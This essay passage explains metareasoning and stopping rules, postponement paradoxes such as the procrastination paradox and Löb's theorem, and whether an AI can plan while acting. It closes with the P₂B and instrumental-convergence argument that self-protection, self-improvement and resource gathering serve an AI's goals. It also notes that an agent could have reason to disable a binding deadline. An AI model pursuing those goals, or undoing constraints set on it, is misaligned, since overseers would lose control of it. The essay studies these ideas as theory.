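The rule for a single launch compares the yearly growth of plan quality with the loss rate. Within any one year, though, the AI would run a vast number of computations, such as simulating an engine or checking a proof. Before each one, it could judge whether the result is likely to be worth the time and energy, and whether another computation would be more useful. This is called metareasoning, and much of its modern theory comes from work that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published around 1991.

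### The value of a computation

In this theory, a computation is useful only if it leads to a better action. Suppose the AI's current beliefs $b$ give each available action $i$ an expected utility $\mu_i(b)$. If it stops thinking now, it takes the action that looks best. If it first runs a computation $c$, its beliefs change to some $b'$ that it can't predict exactly. Supposing that it then has to act, the net gain from the computation is

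$$VOC_1(c,b) = E\big[\max_i \mu_i(b')\big] - \max_i \mu_i(b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Suppose an AI rates one engine design at 10 and another at 8. A simulation is equally likely to raise its estimate for the second design to 11 or lower it to 5. In the first case the AI switches designs and gains 1, and in the second it keeps its original choice, so the simulation is worth 0.5 on average, before accounting for the computation it uses. If the simulation could move the estimate only to 9 or 7, it would be worth nothing, because the AI would build the first design either way.

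The AI doesn't have to act straight after one computation, however. Let $V^*(b')$ be what it can expect if it continues in the best possible way from $b'$, after paying for any later computations. The full *value of computation* is then

$$VOC(c,b) = E\big[V^*(b')\big] - \max_i \mu_i(b) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Russell and Wefald's rule is to keep running the computation with the highest value as long as any has positive value, and then act. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (2013), Russell reports that programs built on this approach performed well in game-playing and other search problems.

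Those programs had to approximate, because $V^*$ depends on everything the system might go on to think about. In Sezener's example, a chess player who is short of time may ignore a complicated move because she couldn't work through all its consequences, even though the same first minute of analysis would have been worthwhile if she had an hour left.

### A guess worth one point

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use a problem small enough to solve exactly. A system has to guess whether the answer to a question is yes or no. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before guessing, it can buy simulated samples, each of which comes out "yes" with the same unknown probability $\theta$ as the real answer. At the start, the system treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ yeses in $n$ samples, the probability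 that the real answer is yes is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule of succession again. The system guesses whichever answer is more likely:

| Samples so far | Chance of a right guess | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two that agree | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two that disagree | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three, split two to one | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The first sample is worth 1/3 of a point. Suppose it comes out "yes". A second sample will agree with probability 2/3, raising the expected score to 1/2, and disagree with probability 1/3, lowering it to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is what the system already had. On its own, the second sample is worth nothing, because the system could guess "yes" whatever the result and do just as well. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore stops after one sample, however little computation the next one takes.

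But the system could buy a second sample and then buy a third only if the first two disagree. The third sample would break the tie, so the expected score becomes

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{5} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

This is 1/15 of a point more than the system could expect after one sample. The plan always uses the second sample and uses the third with probability 1/3, so it adds 4/3 samples on average. It is worthwhile if a sample costs less than 0.05 points. At a cost of 0.01 points per sample, the one-step rule earns 0.323 points after costs, while the longer plan earns 0.377.

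The same thing could happen to an AI with a favourite probe design. It may take several tests to make the AI prefer another design. Each test then looks worthless on its own, so under the one-step rule the AI never runs the first one.

### Thinking as a series of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe the whole process as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and chance helps to determine what happens next. Here the actions are computations. The state is the list of results so far, each computation costs $c$, and the system can stop at any point and take the action with the highest expected utility. If it stops after $N$ computations, in state $S_N$, its expected total is

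$$E\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big].$$

Solving this problem means finding the policy, a rule for what to do in every state, that makes this total as large as possible.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy never uses more computations on average than the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the guessing game, knowing $\theta$ exactly would be worth half a point. At 0.01 points per sample, the best policy takes at most 50 samples on average, because taking more would use up more points than the information could add.

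A limit on the average number of steps of thought doesn't always imply a limit in each case. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Hay and colleagues show that if simulating the second option takes little enough computation, the best policy keeps simulating it while the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. A success and a failure cancel out, so the system can return to its initial beliefs any number of times. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, but no limit set in advance would match the best policy.

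In other problems, the number of simulations worth running has a firm limit. If the system is comparing an option of known value with one whose chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each simulation. At a cost of 0.01, the limit is 22.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favors another computation, the best policy would also continue. An AI can therefore trust the rule when it favors more thinking, but the rule sometimes stops too early. Stopping is certainly right if the rule would also stop in every state that further thinking could lead to. The guessing game fails this test after one sample, because a second sample could produce a tie, and at a tie the rule would favor another sample if the penalty for taking it were less than a fifth of a point.

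Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy that looks further ahead without solving the whole problem. It considers any number of future computations but assumes they will all concern the same option. The guessing game has only one unknown quantity, so the policy is exactly right there. With several engines, it would take into account a long series of tests on one engine, but not the possibility of switching between engines as results came in.

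Which question the AI should study first also depends on what else it could do. In an example adapted from Hay and colleagues, the AI can choose between two risky projects and a fallback of known value. The first project is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75. Studying either project reveals its true value but subtracts 0.2 from the total. If the fallback is worth 0, the AI should study the first project first, which gives an expected total of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with the second, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first. So the AI can't give each question a fixed importance score and work down the list.

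Hay and colleagues tested a simplified version of their approach on Go with a 9-by-9 board. They changed how a strong program chose which first moves to simulate, let it stop early when further simulation seemed worth little, and had it save the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games against the original. Saving simulations helped less when the program had so few that stopping early led to bad moves, or so many that extra ones later were of little use.

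Planning several moves ahead is harder to fit into this framework. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) notes that the formal model of Hay and colleagues covers only the first decision in a tree of possible futures. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that deeper in the tree, a computation can reveal new computations as well as update existing beliefs. For example, a study of probe shielding might be worthwhile mainly because it uncovers a question the AI hadn't thought to ask.

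### Learning when to stop

Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate. If further thought never makes decisions worse on average, its benefit must lie between the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information. In the guessing game after one sample, these limits are 0 and 1/6. Putting a weight of 0.4 on the upper limit gives 1/15, the gain from the plan with an occasional third sample. The system learns the weights for the limits and for the cost by playing many practice rounds and keeping the weights that score best.

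The learned rule scored no more than 5.2 per cent below the best possible policy on the guessing game with at most 29 samples per round, whatever the penalty for sampling. Where the best policy used more than one sample, the learned rule beat the one-step rule by 7 to 36 per cent.

Callaway and colleagues also tested two harder problems. In one, the system chose among two to five options with unknown chances of success. In the other, it chose a path through a branching tree and could take a penalty to reveal the reward at each point. They adapted the blinkered policy for the tree because it doesn't directly apply when one reward can affect many paths.

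| Stopping rule | Average score, choosing an option | Average score per step, planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for the larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned rule did slightly worse than the blinkered one when choosing an option but better when planning a path. Thinking as long as possible did worst on both, and on the tree the penalty for computation was larger than any reward it could get. But these are toy problems with known rules, and the system had an exact description of how each computation would change its beliefs.

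The best weights depended heavily on the penalty for thinking. When each sample in the guessing game carried a large penalty, the one-step value predicted the true value of computation perfectly. When the penalty was very small, the prediction relied more on the value of perfect information. Looking one step ahead is therefore least reliable for an AI that loses almost nothing by thinking.

Metareasoning also takes time. To test whether it is still worthwhile, Callaway and colleagues imagined a manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for a needless evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours, but the learned rule takes only a few milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. The rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally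 among the cities. This comparison leaves out the rule's training time, which matters little if the manager will face many tornadoes.

### Programs that always have an answer

An AI can also apply this reasoning to a whole program instead of to each computation. This is easiest with an anytime algorithm, which always has an answer ready. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* shows how to build one for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. The AI could use a similar program to choose the order in which its probes visit stars.

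Two runs of the same program may improve their answers at very different speeds, so an AI can't always choose the best stopping time before it starts. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) therefore developed a method for monitoring progress while the program runs. The system uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the answer is to improve by a given amount in a given time. It combines these estimates with the value of having an answer of each quality at each moment. It then works backwards from the last possible moment to decide when to stop, continue, or check again.

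Suppose a program has a plan worth 0.4, and each month of running it costs 0.1. In the first month, the program has an even chance of improving the plan to 0.6. If it succeeds, it will reach 0.8 in the second month, and if it fails, it will make no further progress. Stopping at once, after one month or after two months would each give an expected 0.4 after costs, so no fixed stopping time is any better than not running the program. But if the AI checks after a month and continues only if the plan has improved, it can expect

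$$\frac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.2) + \frac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.1) = 0.45.$$

Checking the current answer is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.05. Hansen and Zilberstein's method accounts for this cost and for how accurately the monitor can judge the answer. The AI could accurately judge a route through the stars by its length, but it has no set of correct answers to compare its ethical conclusions with.

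*Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) notes that this kind of monitoring is itself a Markov decision process, so it can use more information than the quality of the latest answer. For example, a program that has just started improving may be more likely to improve further than one that reached the same quality long ago and then stalled. *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control* (Larson and Sandholm) tests a method that records possible paths of progress in a tree. On data from two real-world domains, this method led to significantly better stopping decisions than the established methods it was compared with.

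### Deciding how to decide

All these methods require the AI to think about its own thinking. If it has to decide how long to plan, it seems it should also decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. In 1967, Leonard Savage pointed out that working out a remote digit of pi could cost more than a bet on it would pay, and he wondered whether expected utility theory could account for the cost of thinking without paradox.

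Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers someone who can take either 100 dollars or an offer that pays 200 dollars if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She could guess or try to calculate the answer. She might first buy a book of algorithms, but then she would have to decide whether it was worth buying. Each way of resolving her uncertainty is a new option, and she may be uncertain about that option too.

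Lipman asks whether a description of her situation could ever include all of these options. Let $U(O)$ be her uncertainty about a set of options $O$, and let $D(U(O))$ be all the options she has once she can also try to resolve that uncertainty. The description is complete if

$$O = D(U(O)),$$

because another round of deciding how to decide would then add nothing new.

To find such a set, Lipman starts with the basic actions, adds procedures for choosing among them, then adds procedures for choosing among those, and so on. Even infinitely many rounds may not be enough, because a procedure can draw on every round in turn and so belong to none of them. Lipman continues the construction beyond the ordinary infinite sequence and proves that it eventually reaches a complete set if there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The ordinary sequence is enough under stricter limits,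 such as when each computation has finitely many possible results and depends on finitely many unknowns, with a cap on the number of steps. A physical computer with a deadline would plausibly meet these conditions.

So we can say without contradiction that a limited reasoner chooses the best decision procedure, as long as "best" means best according to its own perceptions. But Lipman solves a problem for the economist who models the reasoner. The reasoner doesn't work through the infinite sequence, and the proof doesn't give it a way to decide when to stop. The reasoner's perceptions can also be badly wrong. An AI that wrongly believed that more thought was useless would stop at once, and in Lipman's model that would be the correct choice.

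### Why the exact answer is often out of reach

Even one level of metareasoning can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* studies three versions of the problem and shows that all of them are NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An AI choosing which of 50 possible studies to carry out faces about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and each additional study doubles the number.

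In the first version, a system must divide its time among several anytime algorithms. In the example, a newspaper company has a few hours of computing time to improve the delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it saves the most by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should spend all of them on the third. The extra hour changes the entire plan, so the company can't build the best schedule one hour at a time. The problem remains hard even if the company can predict exactly how much it would save by working on each city for a given time.

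In the second version, a system has to decide which of several actions to evaluate, like a robot with time to test only some of the sites where it might dig for metal. This problem is NP-hard even if the system can test each action only once and each test has just two possible results.

In the third version, which Conitzer and Sandholm consider the most significant, the system chooses tests to find out what the world is like. A robot comes to a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and a mistake destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen for the landing, or try to walk around the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can settle the question alone. With time for two, it should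 drop an object first, which raises the expected utility from 1/3 to 5/12. If it starts with either of the other tests, the second test adds nothing, so the best first step again depends on what the system can do next. In general, this version is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, which may make it harder than the NP-hard problems above.

These results concern the hardest cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say the results are not an argument against metareasoning. The first version becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a problem gains less than the hour before. This is often true late in a project but not at the beginning, when a program may need time to set up before it improves anything.

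Approximate methods can also do well on problems that are hard in theory. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) study robots that must find a plan and carry it out before a deadline. For example, a robot may have to catch a bus that leaves in 30 minutes and have several possible routes to the station. It must divide its planning time among the routes without knowing how long each will take to plan or to travel. Sung and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, but their quick approximate method performed almost as well as a much slower search.

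A more powerful AI might still have this difficulty, because it would also have more computations to choose from. Sezener cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, choosing computations perfectly is harder than solving the original problem. A system that tried to choose perfectly could easily perform worse than one that did no metareasoning, although a modest amount may work better than either.

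### What each shortcut gives up

The simplest way to end the regress is a fixed rule, such as planning for a century and then launching. It takes no further thought once the AI has adopted it, but it is as inflexible as any fixed deadline. In the guessing game, the system could simply buy three samples every time:

| Cost of a sample | One-step rule | Third sample only after a tie | Always three samples |
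|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.323 | 0.377 | 0.370 |
| 0.05 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.050 | −0.050 |

The fixed rule does almost as well as the more flexible plan and beats the one-step rule when each sample uses few resources, but it loses points overall when each sample uses many. A fixed rule therefore works well only if it was based on a good estimate of the resources thinking would use.

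A quick estimate of the value of computation, such as the one-step or blinkered rule, responds better to new results. The AI uses the estimate without asking how much effort it should have put into producing it, so the regress stops there. However, the one-step rule misses series of computations that are valuable only together, and the blinkered rule misses the value of combining work on different options. The AI can reduce these errors by looking further ahead, but the estimate then takes more computation.

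Learning a policy for when to stop thinking moves most of the computation into training, and some developers now train language models in a related way to limit how much they think. A learned policy works only if the training problems resemble the real one. For instance, a system trained on guessing games with a high penalty for each sample could learn to stop after one sample and then do badly when the penalty was low.

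Russell and Subramanian give the problem to the system's designer. They ask which program, of all those a given machine could run, would achieve the highest expected utility in the environments it will face. That program has *bounded optimality*, even if some of its individual decisions are poor. It may use metareasoning or simple reflexes, whichever works better on that machine. Because the designer has already chosen the method, the program doesn't need to check that its method is the best one while it runs.

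Russell and Subramanian show that designers can find such programs efficiently for one class of systems. This is too much to expect in general, so they also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it can match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. Under either standard, the designer has to know what environments the program will face, and the program may still handle a particular decision badly. An AI that can rewrite its own program faces the same problem again, because it has to decide how long to spend looking for a better one.

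### A decision that comes only once

The AI with the probes can learn from past engineering projects, but it has no such record to help it decide what to use the stars for, and it won't get to make that decision again with hindsight.

Learned policies need a lot of practice. The system that Callaway and colleagues built played 1.25 million practice rounds of the guessing game to learn when to stop, although it later needed only about 10,000 to find good weights for choosing among options. The researchers expect their method to be most useful when a system faces the same kind of problem many times. The AI could instead practice on simulated decisions about imaginary universes, but it would have to build those simulations from its current beliefs. If it has overlooked an important moral question, its simulations will omit that question too, and it will learn to stop without considering it.

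This lack of data matters most when waiting carries almost no risk. Suppose the AI's best plan would secure half of the attainable value, and another year of thought might produce an insight worth 10 percentage points more. If waiting a year carries a 0.1 per cent risk of losing everything the plan would secure, the year is worthwhile when the chance of such an insight is above 1 in 200. The AI might be able to judge that from a long record of comparable work. If the risk is one in a billion, the chance need only be above 1 in 200 million. No realistic record could show whether it is, so the AI would have to rely on its assumptions about where insights come from.

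## Could a patient agent postpone acting for ever?

When waiting carries almost no risk, even a tiny expected gain justifies another year of planning. If every year offers such a gain, the agent may never act.

The simplest case is a button that an agent can press only once. If the agent presses it in year $t$, it gets $t$ units of value, so it would get 1 unit for pressing in year 1 or 100 units for pressing in year 100. The agent lives forever, faces no danger and doesn't mind when it gets the units. Every year, it can get one more unit by waiting another year to press. An agent that always takes the better-looking option therefore never presses the button and gets nothing.

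The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar puzzle in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. Whatever day she chooses, the wine would have been better the day after, but if she never opens the bottle, she gets no pleasure from it.

Expected utility theory can't determine when the agent should act, because no option has the highest expected utility, just as there is no largest whole number. More thought wouldn't help, since even an ideal reasoner would find no best year to act.

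Never pressing is still the worst plan. An agent that compared whole plans at the start could see this, pick year 1,000 arbitrarily, and get 1,000 units. The agent that waits forever makes its mistake by deciding one year at a time. Each year it compares pressing now with keeping the chance to press later, and it values that chance as if it were eventually going to press.

An agent can postpone acting for ever even if its payoff is bounded. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that gets a single reward of $(k-1)/k$ if it acts in step $k$. That is 0.5 in step 2, 0.9 in step 10 and 0.99 in step 100. An agent with a known lifetime should act in its last step, so agents with longer lifetimes wait longer, and one that lives for ever never acts and gets zero. Hutter's summary is that "immortal agents are lazy". Plan quality can behave in the same way. On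 the slow curve of returns to planning, it keeps rising towards 100 per cent, so if the loss rate is zero, there is no best time to stop planning and act.

### Saving without end

An investing agent with an end date should switch to acting a fixed time before that date, but an agent without one has no date to count back from. If its capacity grows continuously at 5 per cent a year, one unit becomes about 148 after a century and about 22,000 after two. Whenever the agent plans to use it all, it could have about 5 per cent more by waiting another year.

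Economists met this problem when they asked how much a nation should save. In 1928, Frank Ramsey gave everyone's well-being the same weight whenever they lived, because he thought discounting later well-being was "ethically indefensible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) shows that this can leave a planner with no best policy, even when resources don't grow. In an example attributed to David Gale, infinitely many generations share a cake that never spoils, and each extra bite is worth less to a generation than the one before. Moving cake from a generation with more to one with less always helps, so the ideal is equal shares. But an equal share of a finite cake among infinitely many generations is zero, which is the worst possible division.

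With growth, the planner may save everything. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains how it arises when the population grows exponentially and the planner counts every person equally. Savings allow a later splurge, in which people consume some of the capital. The longer the planner delays the splurge, the more people there are to enjoy it, so it never happens. Shiell avoids this by ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. Consumption must fall after a splurge, so the planner no longer has a reason to save for one. But the planner must then sometimes turn down extra consumption that would harm nobody.

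Patience doesn't always lead to endless saving, however. In the encyclopedia's simplest growing economy, a planner who doesn't discount should save a share

$$s^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

of output, where $\sigma$ is the percentage by which an extra unit of consumption loses value when consumption rises by 1 per cent. If $\sigma$ is 2, the planner saves half of output and people consume the other half, forever. The early generations are poorer, so what they consume is worth more than the larger amount it could have become for their rich descendants. As $\sigma$ falls towards 1, the share saved approaches 100 per cent. An AI whose goal has steeply diminishing returns would therefore act while it invested. But an AI that values the billionth galaxy as much as the first would have no such reason to start early.

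Rendall (2018) argues in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge* that people who gave the future equal weight could never get trapped in endless saving. This is right about whole plans, since a plan that never spends anything produces nothing and no utilitarian would choose it. Rendall thinks the real problem is that we can't foresee the end of the world, so a saver might not spend everything in time.

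### A horizon that keeps moving

Even an impatient agent can postpone acting for ever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. Acting now gives a reward of 1/2, acting in the next step gives 2/3, the step after that gives 3/4, and so on. The agent therefore plans to wait one step and then act. But when that step arrives, the following one is within its horizon and offers a larger reward, so it waits again. Because it always plans to act in the next step, it never acts and receives no reward.

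An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 per step would act after 30 steps and get 31/32. This kind of discounting reduces value by the same proportion at every step, so the agent never has a reason to change its plan as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter show that no other discounting based only on the length of the delay has this property in every environment. Many people, for example, prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer to take the $100 at once. Economists often model this pattern with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows that hyperbolic discounting can make a simulated agent procrastinate.

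Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is also a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that this rarely harms their play, presumably because few games keep raising the reward for delay. A planning phase might keep raising it, so an AI that reviewed its plan every year and counted only rewards in the following century would be at more risk of postponing action for ever.

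### Leaving it to a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, described another way in which a button might never be pressed. In this *procrastination paradox*, waiting doesn't increase the reward. An endless series of agents, one for each day, achieve their goal if any of them ever presses the button. The agents might be successive versions of one AI. Pressing takes a little effort, so each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

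Monday's agent reasons as follows:

1. Tuesday's agent follows the same rule, and it will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If it presses, then somebody presses the button after Monday.
3. If it leaves the button alone, it must have proved that somebody will press after Tuesday.
4. Whatever Tuesday's agent proves is true.
5. So in this case, too, somebody presses the button after Monday.
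6. Somebody will therefore press the button later whatever I do, so I can leave it alone.

Tuesday's agent can reason in the same way about Wednesday's, and so can each later agent about its successor. Every agent then has a proof that a later one will press the button, and none of them presses it. The weak point is step 4, where each agent trusts the next one's proofs.

An AI that improves itself would need some trust of this kind. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how such an AI could reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than it is, when it can't predict exactly what they will do. The online article *Vingean reflection* compares this AI to the people who built the chess computer Deep Blue. They knew how it searched for moves, so they were justified in believing that it was trying to win. Similarly, an AI would need a general argument that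 its successor reasons well.

### Why trust is hard to prove

Logicians can make "trust" precise. Suppose that the agents reason in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and write $\square\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in this system". To trust the system about $\varphi$ is to accept $\square\varphi \to \varphi$, which means that if there is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that

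$$\text{if } \vdash (\square\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "the system can prove". In other words, the system can prove that it is trustworthy about a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. Now let $\varphi$ be "1 = 2". If the system could prove that it was trustworthy about this, it could also prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't vouch for all of its own proofs.

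*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to an AI that wants to rewrite its own code. The AI can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound, so it can't give general permission to act to a successor that reasons in the same way. One solution the paper considers is to let the successor prove theorems but forbid it from acting. In the button case, the original agent would then have to press the button itself.

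Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers two copies of a program, each of which cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes its conclusion true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that the proof does exist. With the button, a proof that somebody will press later works against its own conclusion, because it gives each agent a reason not to press.

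Löb's theorem blocks step 4 if all the agents use the same system. A designer could try to avoid this by giving each agent a different system, with an added axiom that the next agent's system is trustworthy. But if the chain never ends, step 4 works again and the paradox returns. Monday's agent can prove that somebody will press the button later. For any particular day, it can also find the proof that day's agent will use and work out that the agent won't press. No finite number of these results contradicts the claim that somebody eventually presses, so the system can be consistent and still be wrong. Its axioms are true only in a nonstandard number system, where the button is pressed on a day that comes after infinitely many others.

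*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explores axioms from which Löb's theorem doesn't follow. Such a logic might let an agent trust its own reasoning without contradiction. But the six steps above rely on trust and never use Löb's theorem, so the logic would still need some other way to stop the agents from leaving each other to press the button.

### What would make the agent act?

An agent might escape these traps if its goal, its circumstances or its rule for choosing were different. The table uses invented numbers to compare five remedies. The investor spends capacity all at once and gets an equal amount of value.

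| Remedy | Button that pays $t$ units | Investor growing 5% a year | Chain of trusting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 1% a year | Presses around year 100 | Never spends | First agent presses |
| 1% yearly chance of failure | Presses around year 100 | Never spends | First agent presses |
| Nothing counts after year 1,000 | Presses in year 1,000 | Spends in year 1,000 | Last agent presses |
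| Binding deadline in year 1,000 | Presses in year 1,000 | Spends in year 1,000 | Agent at the deadline presses |
| Accepting 1,000 units, or any plan that meets the goal | Presses in year 1,000 | Spends in year 138 | Nobody presses |

Without *discounting*, acting extremely late is worth at least as much as acting now, but never acting is worth nothing. Discounting removes this sudden drop in value by making the utility function continuous, so decisions in the far future matter very little. If the discount rate is $\delta$, pressing the button at time $t$ is worth $t\,e^{-\delta t}$, which is highest at $t = 1/\delta$. In the chain of agents, a proof that somebody will eventually press the button is no longer enough, because a very late press may be worth almost nothing.

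But discounting at 1 per cent a year doesn't stop an investor whose capacity grows by 5 per cent from waiting, since the discounted value still rises by 4 per cent a year. Discounting also means caring less about later lives, which Ramsey refused to do. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Diamond published a proof in 1965 that any continuous measure of endless streams of well-being must discount if it rises whenever one generation gains and none loses.

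*A chance of failure* affects timing in the same way as a discount rate, but the agent can still value all times equally. In the chain, Monday's agent can no longer be certain that its successors will press, so it should press unless the effort it would save by waiting is worth more than the risk. The investor still waits, because its capacity grows faster than the risk builds up, and so each extra year of waiting raises its expected value. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000, and it will almost certainly fail before it has spent anything.

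*A finite horizon* solves all three problems, as long as it is a fixed date that doesn't move forward with the agent. The last agent in the chain has no successor, so it presses, and the others are right to rely on it. But the date is hard to justify. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in its mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a planner who counts only what happens up to some date still has to decide what to leave behind in case the world continues. That requires her to value the world after the date, which the horizon was supposed to make unnecessary.

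*A binding deadline* leaves the goal unchanged but limits what the agent can do. For example, the agent might build a launcher that fires automatically in year 1,000. In year 999, waiting would still look better, so the agent would have a reason to disable the launcher. The deadline therefore works only if the agent can't undo it, but then the agent can't delay even for a good reason, such as a flaw it discovers in the last year.

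*Accepting a good enough result* works well when the payoff has a limit. With Hutter's reward, an agent that accepts 99 per cent of the limit acts in step 100. If the payoff is $t$ units, there is no best result to compare with, so any threshold is arbitrary. The remedy does not help the chain of agents at all, since each one already has a proof that the result will be good enough.

An agent could also leave the decision to chance. Suppose it tosses a coin in years 2, 4, 8 and so on, and presses the button the first time the coin lands heads. The expected payoff is

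$$\frac{1}{2}\times 2 + \frac{1}{4}\times 4 + \frac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite, although the agent is practically certain to press eventually. However, half the time it gets only 2 units, and it could improve its chances of a large payoff by skipping the first toss.

### Do physical limits solve the problem?

No real investment can grow by 5 per cent a year forever. At that rate, an AI that started with one galaxy would control all 20 billion reachable galaxies within 475 years, but light takes about 2.5 million years to reach even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

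Once an AI had made full use of the matter nearby, it could grow only by spreading into more space. Its resources would then increase at most with the cube of time. If it also faces a constant loss rate $L$, the value of waiting until year $t$ is proportional to

$$t^3 e^{-Lt},$$

which is highest at $t = 3/L$. So any constant loss rate, however small, gives the AI a best time to act. A loss rate of 0.1 per cent a year puts it at 3,000 years and one in a billion at 3 billion years, although cosmic expansion would limit the AI's growth before then.

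If the AI's yearly risk of failure falls over time, that risk alone may never force it to act. For example, if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the AI has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving forever. But the reachable matter is finite, and more of it drifts out of range every year, so an AI whose goal depends on that matter can't gain by waiting forever.

Even without infinities, an AI with a moving horizon will keep postponing for as long as waiting improves the payoff, which could be thousands of years. Agents may also delay when they have a deadline. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must together perform a costly action a certain number of times within a fixed period. Each agent wants the group to finish but would rather do less itself. They find that a rational agent that can't see the others'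 reasoning tends to put off its share.

A finite chain of successors can fail too, because the last agent acts only if it knows it is the last. If an AI's developers unexpectedly stopped releasing new versions, the final version might have left an important task to a successor that never arrived. To avoid this, each version could refuse to postpone a task unless it knew which later version would do it and by what date, and could check that the later version would exist.

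## Must planning finish before acting begins?

Each year, the agent with the button could only press it or wait. An AI that controls a solar system can mine asteroids, build computers, fly test probes or settle the next star while it plans, and each of these may improve its plan as well as advance its goal. The rule for a single launch was based on the assumption that the AI does none of this before the switch point. If planning and acting can overlap, the AI also has to decide which actions to take early.

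### Preparation as planning

The AI researchers Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo argue in *P₂B* that most good plans begin with steps towards making better plans. The title is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have listed such goals, including self-protection, self-improvement and gathering resources. Kumar and Kokotajlo claim that all of them are cases of one maxim: "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal."

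An agent that can't reach its goal in one obvious step can leave the task to its future self, which will be closer to the goal or able to approach it faster. For example, a person who glances up from her phone while walking is collecting information she will use when she opens the door. For the same reason, it is useful for an AI to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources. Protecting itself keeps a planner with its goal in existence, improving itself helps that planner make better predictions, and gathering resources gives the planner better options.

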